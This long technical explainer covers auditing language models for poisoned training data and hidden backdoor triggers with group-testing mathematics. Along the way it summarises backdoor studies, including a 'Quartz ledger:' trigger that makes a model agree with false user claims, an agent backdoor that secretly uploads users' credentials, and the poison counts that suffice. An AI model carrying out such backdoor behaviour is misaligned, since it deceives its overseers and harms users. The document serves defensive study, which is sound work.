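# Pooled and adaptive search for poisoned training data and hidden backdoor triggers

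## Poisoned examples, hidden triggers and what it costs to test for them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some training items, such as web pages, labelled images or question-and-answer pairs, so that the model learns a behaviour the developer did not intend. Each added or altered item is a *poisoned example*. Language models are exposed because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

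Many poisoning attacks plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. A trigger can be a phrase in a prompt or a small patch in an image. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so the usual evaluations can fail to detect a backdoor (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*).

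A developer who suspects poisoned data or a hidden trigger has to find a few documents among hundreds of millions, or one phrase among more phrases than anyone could try. The obvious way to save effort is to test items in groups and choose each group based on earlier results. How much this saves depends on how much effort each test takes and what it can detect.

### A backdoor in a model that answers geography questions

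Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted a backdoor in several small open language models by fine-tuning them (training the finished models a little further) on questions about capital cities. Many of the questions include a suggestion from the user, for instance that the capital of Peru is Quito, and the clean examples teach the model to answer Lima anyway. In the poisoned examples, Khilar put a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user, right or wrong. The training set covered 171 facts with 12 examples each, and one example in eight carried the trigger, or roughly 256 of 2,052. After training, the model corrects a user who suggests Quito, unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees.

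The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Khilar measured it on 96 prompts, and for a working backdoor it is close to 1.00. Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on 96 prompts without the trigger, was about 0.88, the same as it would have been without the backdoor. An attacker wants both rates to be high, since the model's owner would notice a drop in clean accuracy.

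The ordinary answers contain no clue to the phrase. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token strings, and an auditor would not know how long the phrase is.

### Searching the data and searching the inputs

An auditor can search the training data for poisoned examples, or search possible inputs for one that sets off the behaviour. Often only the developer has access to the training data, but searching inputs requires only the model, so anyone who has downloaded an open model can try it.

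The hard part is finding either a poisoned document or the trigger phrase, because having one makes the other much easier to find. A poisoned document usually contains the trigger, so a careful reader has a fair chance of spotting it, and an auditor who knows the trigger can search the corpus for it.

Both searches look for very few items among very many, and *group testing* is the mathematics of finding them with as few tests as possible. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) introduced it when the US was testing all military draftees for syphilis. Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from several men and analysing the mixture once. A negative result clears the whole group, and after a positive one the laboratory retests each member. If a share p of the men are infected and the groups have n members, the expected number of analyses per man is 1/n + 1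 − (1 − p)^n. The 1/n is each man's share of the pooled analysis, and the rest is the chance that his group tests positive and he needs a retest. With 1% infected and groups of 11, this comes to 0.20, a saving of 80%. Even with the best group size, the saving shrinks to 28% when 15% are infected and to 1% when 30% are. Dorfman wrote that the method is worthwhile only if the defect is rare and one observation on a group is cheaper than separate observations on its members. The method also depends on the syphilis test staying positive when infected blood is greatly diluted, which Dorfman confirms in a footnote.

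The same terms apply to training data. A *pool* is a group of items that an auditor tests together, and a *pooled test* is one whose result depends on whether the pool contains any of the sought items, or on how many. *Verifiable Deep Quantitative Group Testing* (2025) defines both the usual yes-or-no test and a "quantitative" test that returns the number of defective items. A measured attack success rate fits neither definition exactly, because it is a graded number rather than a yes-or-no result or a count. Dilution is a larger worry, because a pool may contain too few poisoned examples to turn the result positive. The minimum number needed is the test's *threshold*. It was one infected sample in Dorfman's blood test, but it may be far higher for a test that trains a model.

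Dorfman's procedure is a simple *adaptive search*, because the first round of results determines who gets a retest. In a *non-adaptive search* the auditor fixes all the tests beforehand and can run them at the same time, which saves time when each test is a training run that lasts days. The *budget* of a search is the number of tests it may use.

### Four kinds of test

The most direct test is to read the documents, but paying people to do this is expensive. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labels for 5,000 TikTok comments cost $416, or about 8 cents each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. A small classifier built for one purpose is cheaper still. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI ran a classifier with half a billion parameters over all 23.6 billion web documents, which contain 24 trillion tokens, using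 about 90,000 hours of chip time on AMD's MI300X. A comparable Nvidia chip, the H100, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Large general-purpose models fall in between. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives input prices of $0.10 per million tokens for GPT-6 Luna and $2 for GPT-6 Sol, with output priced five times as high. Documents in Essential-Web average about 1,000 tokens. Providers also charge for the instructions sent with each document and for the model's answers, and these can cost more than the documents. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, estimated that using Google's Gemini Flash to sort all of FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus, by school grade would cost about $46 million. They instead had the large model label a sample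 and trained small classifiers on those labels.

An auditor can get a different kind of evidence by training a *submodel* on a pool, a chosen subset of the data, and probing the submodel for the planted behaviour. If the behaviour appears, the subset held enough poison to cause it. Small submodels have become very cheap to train. Willison (2026) relays a January report from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a GPT-2-level model in 3.04 hours for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. Larger submodels are still expensive. Li and colleagues needed 100 hours on eight Nvidia B200 chips to train a 5-billion-parameter model on 88 billion tokens, and a B200 cost $9.52 an hour to rent in late November, according to the index in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

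An auditor can also start with a model known to misbehave, remove a pool from its training data and probe again. Removing the pool exactly means retraining the model from scratch without it. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, that would take nearly eight times as much computing as the 5-billion-parameter run, under the usual assumption that computing grows with parameters multiplied by tokens. Unlearning methods avoid full retraining by editing the trained model to imitate the effect of removal, while *training data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, without removing anything. Both take less computing than retraining, but their results are less certain.

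Finally, the auditor can test the trained model instead of the data. A *query* is one input to a trained model and the output it returns. At Luna's and Sol's prices, a million queries of 100 input and 100 output tokens each cost from tens of dollars to a little over a thousand.

| Test | What the auditor must know beforehand | Approximate cost, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier reads 1 million web documents | What poisoned text looks like | $10 |
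| GPT-6 Luna or Sol reads 1 million web documents | What poisoned text looks like | $100 or $2,000, plus instructions and answers |
| Train a submodel of GPT-2's standard on a pool | A symptom to probe for | $73 |
| Train a 5-billion-parameter submodel on a pool | A symptom to probe for | $7,600 |
| Retrain a 13-billion-parameter model without a pool | A symptom to probe for | $58,000 |
| Send 1 million short queries at Luna's or Sol's price | What misbehaviour looks like | $60 or $1,200 |

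Chip rental indexes disagree, so the dollar figures are rough, but the ratios between them are too large for the disagreement to matter. Training one 5-billion-parameter submodel costs as much as running the small classifier over some 700 million documents, more than twice the number in the 13-billion-parameter model's whole training set, assuming 1,000 tokens per document. An auditor who trains submodels is therefore paying for the ability to catch poison that reading the documents would miss.

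Dorfman's second condition also holds for some tests here but not others. The cost of reading documents depends on the number of tokens, whether they are read singly or in batches, so pooling saves little. But removing documents and retraining the model costs practically the same for one document as for a million. Nobody will pay for hundreds of millions of training runs, so this test is only usable with pooling.

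### Why training-based tests need a symptom

A symptom is a prompt or set of prompts on which a backdoored model misbehaves and a clean one does not. Suppose that Khilar's 2,052 examples came from two suppliers and that one of them inserted all the poison. An auditor trains one submodel on each supplier's examples and asks both about the capital of Peru, with Quito as the user's suggestion. Both answer Lima. The backdoored submodel misbehaves only on prompts that begin with "Quartz ledger:", and an auditor who does not know the phrase has no reason to type it. The auditor has therefore trained two submodels without learning which supplier inserted the poison. Halving the suspects again does not help, because each further round has the same problem.

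An auditor who doesn't know the exact trigger needs only one logged conversation in which the deployed model misbehaved, because the auditor can replay the whole prompt to every submodel without working out which words matter. Some poisoning has no trigger and changes behaviour generally, and in that case any ordinary prompt on the affected subject is enough. Auditors may also be able to find traces of a trigger in a model's weights without running the model, as Khilar attempted.

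An auditor who has the exact trigger phrase may not need submodels to find suspect documents, because searching a corpus for a string takes one pass over the text and no training. Retraining is worthwhile when that search fails because the poisoned documents don't contain the trigger as users type it, or when it returns too much because many innocent documents also contain the trigger. Khilar deliberately created a version of this difficulty by adding decoy phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but come with honest answers.

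Reading the training data doesn't require a symptom to start from, but readers can miss some poisoned examples. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document was an ordinary passage followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, which almost any reader would notice. An example that places Quito in Peru looks wrong only to a reader who knows that it isn't there, and a document written to pass as ordinary text may not look wrong to anyone.

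### Random checking, the baseline

The simplest search is to draw items at random and check them, and any cleverer method has to beat it. If a share p of the items are bad, m independent checks all miss with probability (1 − p)^m. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item, set this equal to 0.05, which gives m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, this is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Conversely, an auditor who has made m checks and found nothing can say with 95% confidence that the share of bad items is below 3/m.

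One poisoned document in a million is a realistic rate for web-scale training. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. At that rate, about 700,000 random checks give an even chance of finding a poisoned document, three million give a 95% chance, and 4.6 million give 99%. Three million checks cost about $30 with the small classifier and $6,000 with GPT-6 Sol, not counting instructions and answers. Human review would cost about $250,000, even if each document were as short as a TikTok comment.

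These calculations assume that a check always recognises a bad item. If it does so only a fraction r of the time, the number of checks rises to 3/(rp). Cleaning a corpus also takes many more checks than finding one poisoned document. To find 90% of the poisoned documents by random checking, an auditor must check about 90% of all documents, unless the first one found reveals a phrase to search for.

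The baseline is impractical for finding triggers. If "Quartz ledger:" were the only string that worked, a random four-token prefix would match it about once in 6 × 10^18 attempts, and 3/p would be about 2 × 10^19 queries. At $60 per million queries, that would cost roughly a thousand trillion dollars. A search for triggers therefore has to exploit either structure that makes certain guesses better than others or a partial signal from near misses.

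A check can also raise false alarms. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, and *recall* is the share of poisoned items that are flagged. *SAGE* (2026) presents a method for cleaning image datasets that starts from a few verified poisoned examples. In one test with 250 poisoned images, the method removed 187 images on average, 126 of them poisoned, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 50%. A rival method, EPIC, removed 87 of the 250 poisoned images, a recall of 35%, but it removed about 40,000 images in total, so its precision was 0.2%.

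The *false positive rate* is the share of clean items wrongly flagged, and when poison is rare it largely determines the precision. A classifier that catches all 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 million and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would leave someone about 260,000 documents to review, of which 250 are poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

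## How few pooled tests can find a rare item

An ideal pooled test is positive when the pool holds at least one sought item and negative otherwise. No one can guarantee that a test that trains a model is this reliable. But mathematicians know almost exactly how many ideal tests it takes to find the sought items, and less reliable yes-or-no tests cannot do it with fewer. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026) survey the results in *Group Testing*, writing n for the number of items and k for the number of sought items among them.

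Two examples give a sense of scale. The first is a set of a million items, with ten to find. The second is a corpus of 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. They trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, which would be about 155 million documents at roughly 1,700 tokens each.

### The counting bound

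There are C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) possible sets of k sought items among n items. A search with T yes-or-no tests can produce at most 2^T different sequences of results. If two possible sets led to the same sequence, the searcher could not tell them apart. Identifying the set with certainty therefore requires 2^T ≥ C(n,k), or T ≥ log2 C(n,k). This bound also holds for adaptive search, where the results so far determine the next pool, because two sets that give the same results also get the same pools.

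There are about 2.8 × 10^53 ways to pick ten items from a million. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 177.5, so the search needs at least 178 tests. For the corpus, the logarithm is 5,165.8, so the minimum is 5,166 tests.

The bound lies between k log2(n/k) and k log2(en/k), where e ≈ 2.718. It therefore grows almost in proportion to k but only slowly with n. Doubling the size of the corpus adds about 250 tests, one for each poisoned document. If the corpus held 260 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, the bound would rise only to about 5,350 tests.

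Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013) proved in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* that no method using T tests can identify the whole set with a probability above 2^T/C(n,k). Below the bound, each test removed halves this maximum probability. With 168 tests on the million items, ten fewer than the minimum, the maximum is about 1 in 700.

The bound also implies that a good pool has about an even chance of testing positive, because a yes-or-no result rules out half of the remaining possibilities only if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

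### Dorfman's scheme at its best pool size

With g items per pool, the first round of Dorfman's scheme takes n/g tests. The second round retests every member of the positive pools. There are at most k such pools, so this round takes at most kg tests. The sum n/g + kg is smallest when the two terms are equal, at g = √(n/k), where it is 2√(nk).

For the million items, the best pool size is 316. The scheme uses 3,165 tests in the first round and up to 3,160 in the second, or up to 6,325 in all. That is far fewer than a million separate tests, but about 36 times the counting bound. For the corpus, the best pool size is 787 documents, and the total is about 393,700 tests, or 76 times the bound.

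The pools are too small to be informative. A pool of 316 items has only a 0.3% chance of holding one of the ten sought items, so the searcher can predict nearly every result. A result with even odds gives one bit of information, while each of these gives about 0.03 bits. Larger pools would be more informative, but Dorfman's second round would then have to retest more items one by one.

### Bisection and binary splitting

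Bisection avoids those individual retests. The searcher starts with a set that contains at least one sought item and tests half of it. If the result is positive, that half contains a sought item, and if it is negative, the other half must contain one, so it needs no test. The searcher then repeats the step on the half that contains a sought item. Finding one sought item among a million takes 20 tests, because 2^20 is just over a million.

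Bisection still works when the set holds several sought items. If the searcher numbers the items and always tests the lower-numbered half first, bisection finds the lowest-numbered sought item and clears every item before it. The searcher can then remove that item and search again. Finding k items this way takes at most k log2 n tests, with the logarithm rounded up. That comes to 200 tests for the million items and 7,000 for the corpus.

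This method wastes tests at the start of each repetition. When ten sought items remain among a million, a pool of half a million has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one, so the first test provides almost no information. In 1972 Frank Hwang proposed *generalized binary splitting*, which starts each repetition with a smaller pool, whose size is a power of two chosen to make the odds of a positive result about even. For the million items, the first pool has 2^16 = 65,536 members and a 49% chance of testing positive. If the result is negative, one test has cleared 65,536 items, and the searcher draws another pool. If it is positive, 16 bisection steps find a sought item. The searcher then updates the counts of remaining items and chooses the next pool size.

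Baldassini and colleagues report that Hwang's method needs at most log2 C(n,k) + k tests, which exceeds the counting bound by at most one test per sought item. The method is therefore guaranteed to succeed within 187 tests for the million items and 5,415 for the corpus. Later refinements have cut the excess to about a quarter of a test per sought item, which leaves very little room for improvement in the ideal case, at least while sought items are rare. When they make up more than about 37% of all items, no pooling scheme can guarantee fewer tests than testing each item separately.

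Even this near-perfect method is expensive when each test is a pretraining run. If retraining a 13-billion-parameter model costs $58,000, 5,166 runs would cost about $300 million. One run would take about a month on eight B200 chips, so running all 5,166 in sequence would take more than 400 years. Even with enough chips to finish a run in a day, the sequence would take 14 years. GPT-6 Sol could read the whole corpus for about $520,000, not counting the cost of instructions and answers.

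Much smaller training runs might be enough, because Hwang's pools are small relative to the corpus. The largest would have 2^19 documents, about half a million, or a third of 1% of the total. If a $73 submodel of GPT-2's standard could reliably show whether a pool contained a single poisoned document, the whole search would cost about $380,000. At three hours each, the runs would still take nearly two years if done one after another.

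### Fixing every pool in advance

A non-adaptive search avoids the wait, since all the runs can start at the same time. The auditor has to choose overlapping pools whose results together identify the sought items. The simplest decoding rule clears every item that appeared in at least one negative pool and flags the rest. It can never clear a sought item, because any pool containing one tests positive. It wrongly flags a clean item only when every pool containing that item also contains a sought item.

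A design is *k-disjunct* if that can never happen, meaning that for any k items and any other item, at least one pool holds the other item and none of the k. Such a design guarantees correct decoding, but it needs many pools because it must work for every possible set of k items. Aldridge and colleagues give a lower bound of about 0.86(k+1)² pools, which is about 54,000 for the corpus, ten times the counting bound. The best-known general argument that such designs exist gives one with about 4,100 pools for the million items, but for the corpus it needs about 2.5 million pools, six times as many tests as Dorfman's scheme.

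An auditor who accepts a small risk of failure needs far fewer pools. The auditor can fill the pools at random, putting each item into each pool with probability 1/(k+1). Each pool then has about a 37% chance of holding no sought item, and about a 1/(ek) chance of both containing a given clean item and testing negative. After T pools, the expected number of clean items still under suspicion is about n(1 − 1/(ek))^T. Choosing T so that this number is 0.05 gives at least a 95% chance that the rule flags the sought items and nothing else. With the exact probabilities, this takes 472 pools for the million items and about 14,900 for the corpus. Putting every item into the same number of randomly chosen pools reduces the number of pools needed by about 23%.

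The slightly more refined *definite defectives* rule also uses the positive results. Aldridge and colleagues illustrate it with seven items and five pools. Two pools are negative, one holding items 1, 3 and 6 and the other items 1 and 5. Items 1, 3, 5 and 6 are therefore clean, and the simplest rule flags items 2, 4 and 7. But one positive pool contains item 2 and no other suspect, and another contains item 4 and no other suspect, so both must be sought items. Item 7 appears in a positive pool only alongside items 2 and 4, which already explain the result. The definite defectives rule therefore flags only items 2 and 4 and treats item 7 as clean, which is reasonable when sought items are rare.

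Random pools require the auditor to guess k beforehand, and a large underestimate is much worse than an equally large overestimate. Under the simplest rule, if the true number of sought items is c times the guess, the auditor needs e^(c−1)/c times as many tests as with a correct guess. Guessing half the true number requires 36% more tests, and guessing double requires 21% more. Guessing ten times too high requires about four times as many tests, but guessing ten times too low requires about 800 times as many, because nearly every pool then contains a sought item and tests positive. Since an attacker will not reveal how many documents were planted, it is safer to guess high or to use a few adaptive tests to estimate k first.

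### What adaptivity buys and what it costs

Adaptive search usually needs fewer tests, while non-adaptive search needs only one round. A two-round search offers much of both benefits. In the first round, the auditor tests random pools and applies the simplest rule, stopping while some clean items are still under suspicion. In the second, the auditor tests each remaining suspect individually. For the corpus, testing about 8,400 pools leaves about 680 clean documents under suspicion along with the 250 poisoned ones. The second round then takes about 930 tests, for a total of about 9,300. The final answer is always correct, but the number of tests depends on chance.

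This scheme has two rounds, like Dorfman's, but needs only about 1/42 as many tests because it uses overlapping pools of about 600,000 documents each, compared with 787 in Dorfman's.

| Method | Rounds | Tests: 10 among 1 million | Tests: 250 among 155 million | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | any number | 178 | 5,166 | lower limit for certainty |
| Hwang's binary splitting | many | up to 187 | up to 5,415 | certain |
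| Repeated bisection | many | up to 200 | up to 7,000 | certain |
| Random pools, then single tests | 2 | about 330 on average | about 9,300 on average | certain |
| Random pools, simplest rule | 1 | 472 | about 14,900 | at least 95% likely to be exactly right |
| Dorfman's scheme | 2 | up to 6,325 | up to about 393,700 | certain |

Binary splitting can run some tests in parallel. A variant in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) divides the items into k subsets and searches each by bisection, removing every item it finds before looking for the next. An auditor with enough chips could search all the subsets at once. With 250 subsets, each would have 620,000 documents, and a subset with one poisoned document would take about 20 rounds. The subset with the most poisoned documents would typically have four or five by chance, so the whole search would take about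 100 rounds. At a day per round, that is a little over three months, compared with 14 years for the same number of runs in sequence.

In theory, adaptive testing can lose its advantage entirely. Aldridge and colleagues report that when k grows no faster than about n^0.41, one round of well-designed pools can approach the counting bound as n increases, provided that the auditor accepts a chance of error that shrinks toward zero. In the corpus, k is about n^0.29, well within this range. The obstacle is decoding, because with ordinary random pools, the methods that reach the bound have to search an impractical number of candidate sets, and there is evidence that any fast method needs at least about 1.44 times the minimum number of tests. Specially structured pools allow fast decoding at the bound, but the proof is for very large n and does not give the number of tests needed for a corpus of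 155 million documents.

### Certainty, high probability and approximate recovery

Some of these methods offer *guaranteed recovery*, which means they identify exactly the right items whatever those items are. Others offer *recovery with high probability*, which allows a small chance, over the random choice of pools or of sought items, that the answer is wrong. The distinction hardly matters for adaptive search, because Hwang's method guarantees recovery and is already close to the bound. It matters much more for a single round, where recovery with high probability takes 14,900 random pools, while a disjunct design, which guarantees recovery, needs at least 54,000.

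Raising the chance of success from 95% to 99.5% with random pools and the simplest rule adds only about 1,600 tests to the 14,900 needed for the corpus. In *A Probably Approximately Correct Analysis of Group Testing Algorithms*, Bharadwaja H. and Murthy (2024) show that for three common decoding rules and a fixed tolerance of mistakes, the number of tests that suffices also grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

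*Approximate recovery* allows some mistakes in the answer. The choice of rule depends on which mistakes an auditor can accept, since the simplest rule only errs by flagging too many items and definite defectives only errs by flagging too few. A developer who wants to clean a corpus should prefer the simplest rule, because deleting a few clean documents does almost no harm. With about 8,100 random pools, that rule would flag all 250 poisoned documents and about 1,000 clean ones. Deleting them all would remove less than one clean document in 100,000. Definite defectives would better suit someone who wants to accuse a supplier of planting documents, because it doesn't flag clean ones.

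Letting the auditor miss a tenth of the sought items reduces the number of tests by at most about a tenth. A crude way to achieve this reduction is to leave a tenth of the corpus untested and declare it clean. When random pools cover the whole corpus, the threshold for success is about k log2(n/k) tests, or 4,800 for the corpus. For large n, a search with slightly more tests than this can identify nearly all the sought items, given unlimited computing for the decoding, while a search with slightly fewer identifies almost none. An auditor who can run only half the necessary tests would therefore do better with binary splitting, which finds the items one at a time and would find about half of them.

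### Wrong results

Training runs are noisy, and a probe for a planted behaviour can give a false positive or a false negative. Either error can ruin a plain bisection, because the remaining steps search only the half that the wrong result selected, which may contain no poisoned items. A search through a million items takes 20 steps, and if 5% of results are wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. If the errors are independent, running each test three times and taking the majority result raises that chance to 86%, and running it five times raises it to 98%.

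Repeating every test is wasteful, but the counting argument shows that some extra tests are unavoidable. If each result is wrong with probability ρ, it carries at most 1 − h(ρ) bits, where h(ρ) = −ρ log2 ρ − (1−ρ) log2(1−ρ). Baldassini and colleagues obtained this limit by treating the tests as a noisy communication channel that transmits which set is being sought. The minimum number of tests therefore rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − h(ρ)). For the corpus, the minimum rises from 5,166 to about 5,620 when 1% of results are wrong, and to 10,330 when 11% are. When 40% are wrong, it reaches about 178,000, because a result barely better than a coin toss carries little information.

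Practical methods for noisy tests modify those designed for error-free tests. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) replaces the bisection steps with a form of binary search that tolerates wrong answers. For random pools, the simplest rule clears every document in a negative pool, so one false negative would clear every poisoned document in that pool. An error-tolerant version clears a document only after it has appeared in enough negative pools.

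The kind of error also matters. Crashed training runs are the easiest to handle because the auditor knows to repeat them. If a tenth of runs crash, the search needs about a ninth more runs. Dilution, where a sought item in a pool has no effect, is harder to handle. Aldridge and colleagues describe a model in which this happens to each sought item independently with probability ϑ, so a pool with many sought items is more likely to test positive than a pool with one. When k is small and fixed, the number of tests grows as 1/(1−ϑ)², so the search needs about four times as many tests if ϑ is one half. Repeating a test helps with these random failures, but it doesn't help if the attack needs more than one poisoned document, because a pool with only one would test negative every time.

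An auditor might limit pool size to reduce dilution. Every document must appear in some pool, so a limit of s documents per pool requires at least n/s tests. Binary splitting starting from pools of that size takes about n/s + k log2 s tests. With a limit of 1,000 documents, searching the corpus would take roughly 157,500 tests, about 30 times the counting bound, and nearly all of them would be first-pass tests that come back negative.

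### Tests that return a number

If a test returns the number of sought items in the pool, each result can carry much more than one bit. For example, if a pool has three sought items and one half has one, the searcher knows without another test that the other half has two. Each result has k + 1 possible values, so T tests can give at most (k+1)^T sequences of results. This divides the counting bound by log2(k+1), as *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* (2023) sets out. The minimum falls from 178 tests to 52 for the million items, and from 5,166 to about 650 for the corpus.

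Non-adaptive pools need about twice that number, because the count in a large random pool is partly predictable. With 250 sought items, each in the pool with probability one half, the count will nearly always fall between 100 and 150, so a test has about 50 likely results rather than 251. The best adaptive method that Aldridge and colleagues cite also uses about twice the minimum. An adaptive search could in principle choose pools whose counts are harder to predict, but whether adaptivity reduces the number of counting tests is an open question.

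An attack success rate is not an exact count, and it would probably vary between training runs even with identical data. *The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem* (Li, Sangwan and colleagues, 2026) studies counts with random error. One of its two decoding methods scores each item by the correlation between its presence in a pool and the result. The other looks for the set of items whose predicted counts best fit all the results by least squares. Experiments that fit a sparse regression to the behaviour of many submodels use a similar idea. For counts with Gaussian noise, the paper derives upper and lower limits on the number of tests that grow at the same rate. A fixed rate of wrong answers in yes-or-no tests multiplies the counting bound by a constant, whereas noise in the counts typically makes the number of tests needed for exact recovery grow faster as the problem gets larger.

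## Why a pool may need many poisoned examples before its test turns positive

Training a submodel on a pool is far less sensitive than an ideal pooled test, because a model usually has to train on many poisoned examples before it learns the planted behaviour. If the number it needs is close to the number the attacker planted, repeatedly halving the set of suspect examples soon stops working.

### Between 100 and 250 documents

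The most extensive measurements come from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data, and they ran every set-up with three random seeds.

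The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after the trigger. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

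The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result hardly changed even though the share fell more than twentyfold, so the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

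An auditor can use very large pools because clean documents don't dilute poisoned ones the way clean blood dilutes infected blood. But a pool with too few poisoned documents will test negative no matter how small it is.

Souly and colleagues trained no models with between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, but the charts that Anthropic published with the study offer some evidence of what happens in that range. They plot perplexity against the number of poisoned documents a model has seen so far. The curve starts to climb after about 100 to 125 documents in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, after 100 to 200 in the 2-billion model, and after 150 to 250 in the smallest. A small submodel takes less compute to train than a large one, but it may therefore be a less sensitive test.

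### Fine-tuning and other behaviours

Souly and colleagues also tested a second backdoor, which switches a model's output from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more of them when they made up a large part of each training batch, perhaps because it then learned from them in fewer separate steps.

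Fine-tuning took fewer examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German backdoor, with a success rate above 80%, from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The amount of clean data also made little difference when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Training settings had a large effect. With 1,000 examples in total, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

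Most of these test behaviours are harmless and easy to measure. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The backdoors were also easy to weaken. Fine-tuning on 100 German questions answered in English cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

Work from 2026 supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to act as a software agent that secretly uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs, and counted the backdoor as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned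 examples reached that rate, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and installation became common only from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports reliable backdoors from far fewer poisoned examples: 23 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one. Both studies used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

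A harmful behaviour that has to survive further training can need far more poisoned documents than gibberish does. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to work as command-line agents. The trigger was a string of rare characters, and the planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as sufficed for gibberish, the attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000, it succeeded on 20%. A trigger that occurs naturally in file paths worked much better, reaching 93% with the larger number of documents. These backdoors hardly showed until the models had learned the chat format in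 later training, so an auditor testing for them would have to put every submodel through that training too.

However, an auditor can use a lower threshold than an attacker, who wants a backdoor that works nearly every time. The auditor needs only a clear difference from a clean model. Hu and colleagues tested about 1,000 prompts, so 1.4% is about 14 prompts, and their clean models never produced the command. In one setting of the SilentCall experiments, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Some of those runs failed the 90% standard, but an auditor would recognise even 23% as a positive result because the clean model never uploaded anything. A lower threshold may not help with the gibberish backdoor, because with 100 documents the perplexity curves never rose.

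Some poisoning has no visible threshold. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison placed in public discussions to make models prefer one named entity over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, that preference rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points when 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens were poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's general quality on clean text also declines gradually as the share of poison rises. If an effect depends on the share, splitting the corpus at random is still useless, because each half has the same share of poison as the whole and both halves test equally positive.

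### Why random halving fails

This example is calculated from these results, and no one has run the experiment. An auditor knows the trigger and has a corpus of 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. The auditor splits the corpus in half at random, trains a submodel on each half, and tests whether the trigger makes either submodel produce gibberish.

| Pool | Poisoned documents, average | 95% range | Expected result |
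|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 250 | 250 | Positive |
| Random half | 125 | 110 to 140 | Unknown |
| Random quarter | 62 | 49 to 76 | Negative |
| Random eighth | 31 | 21 to 42 | Negative |

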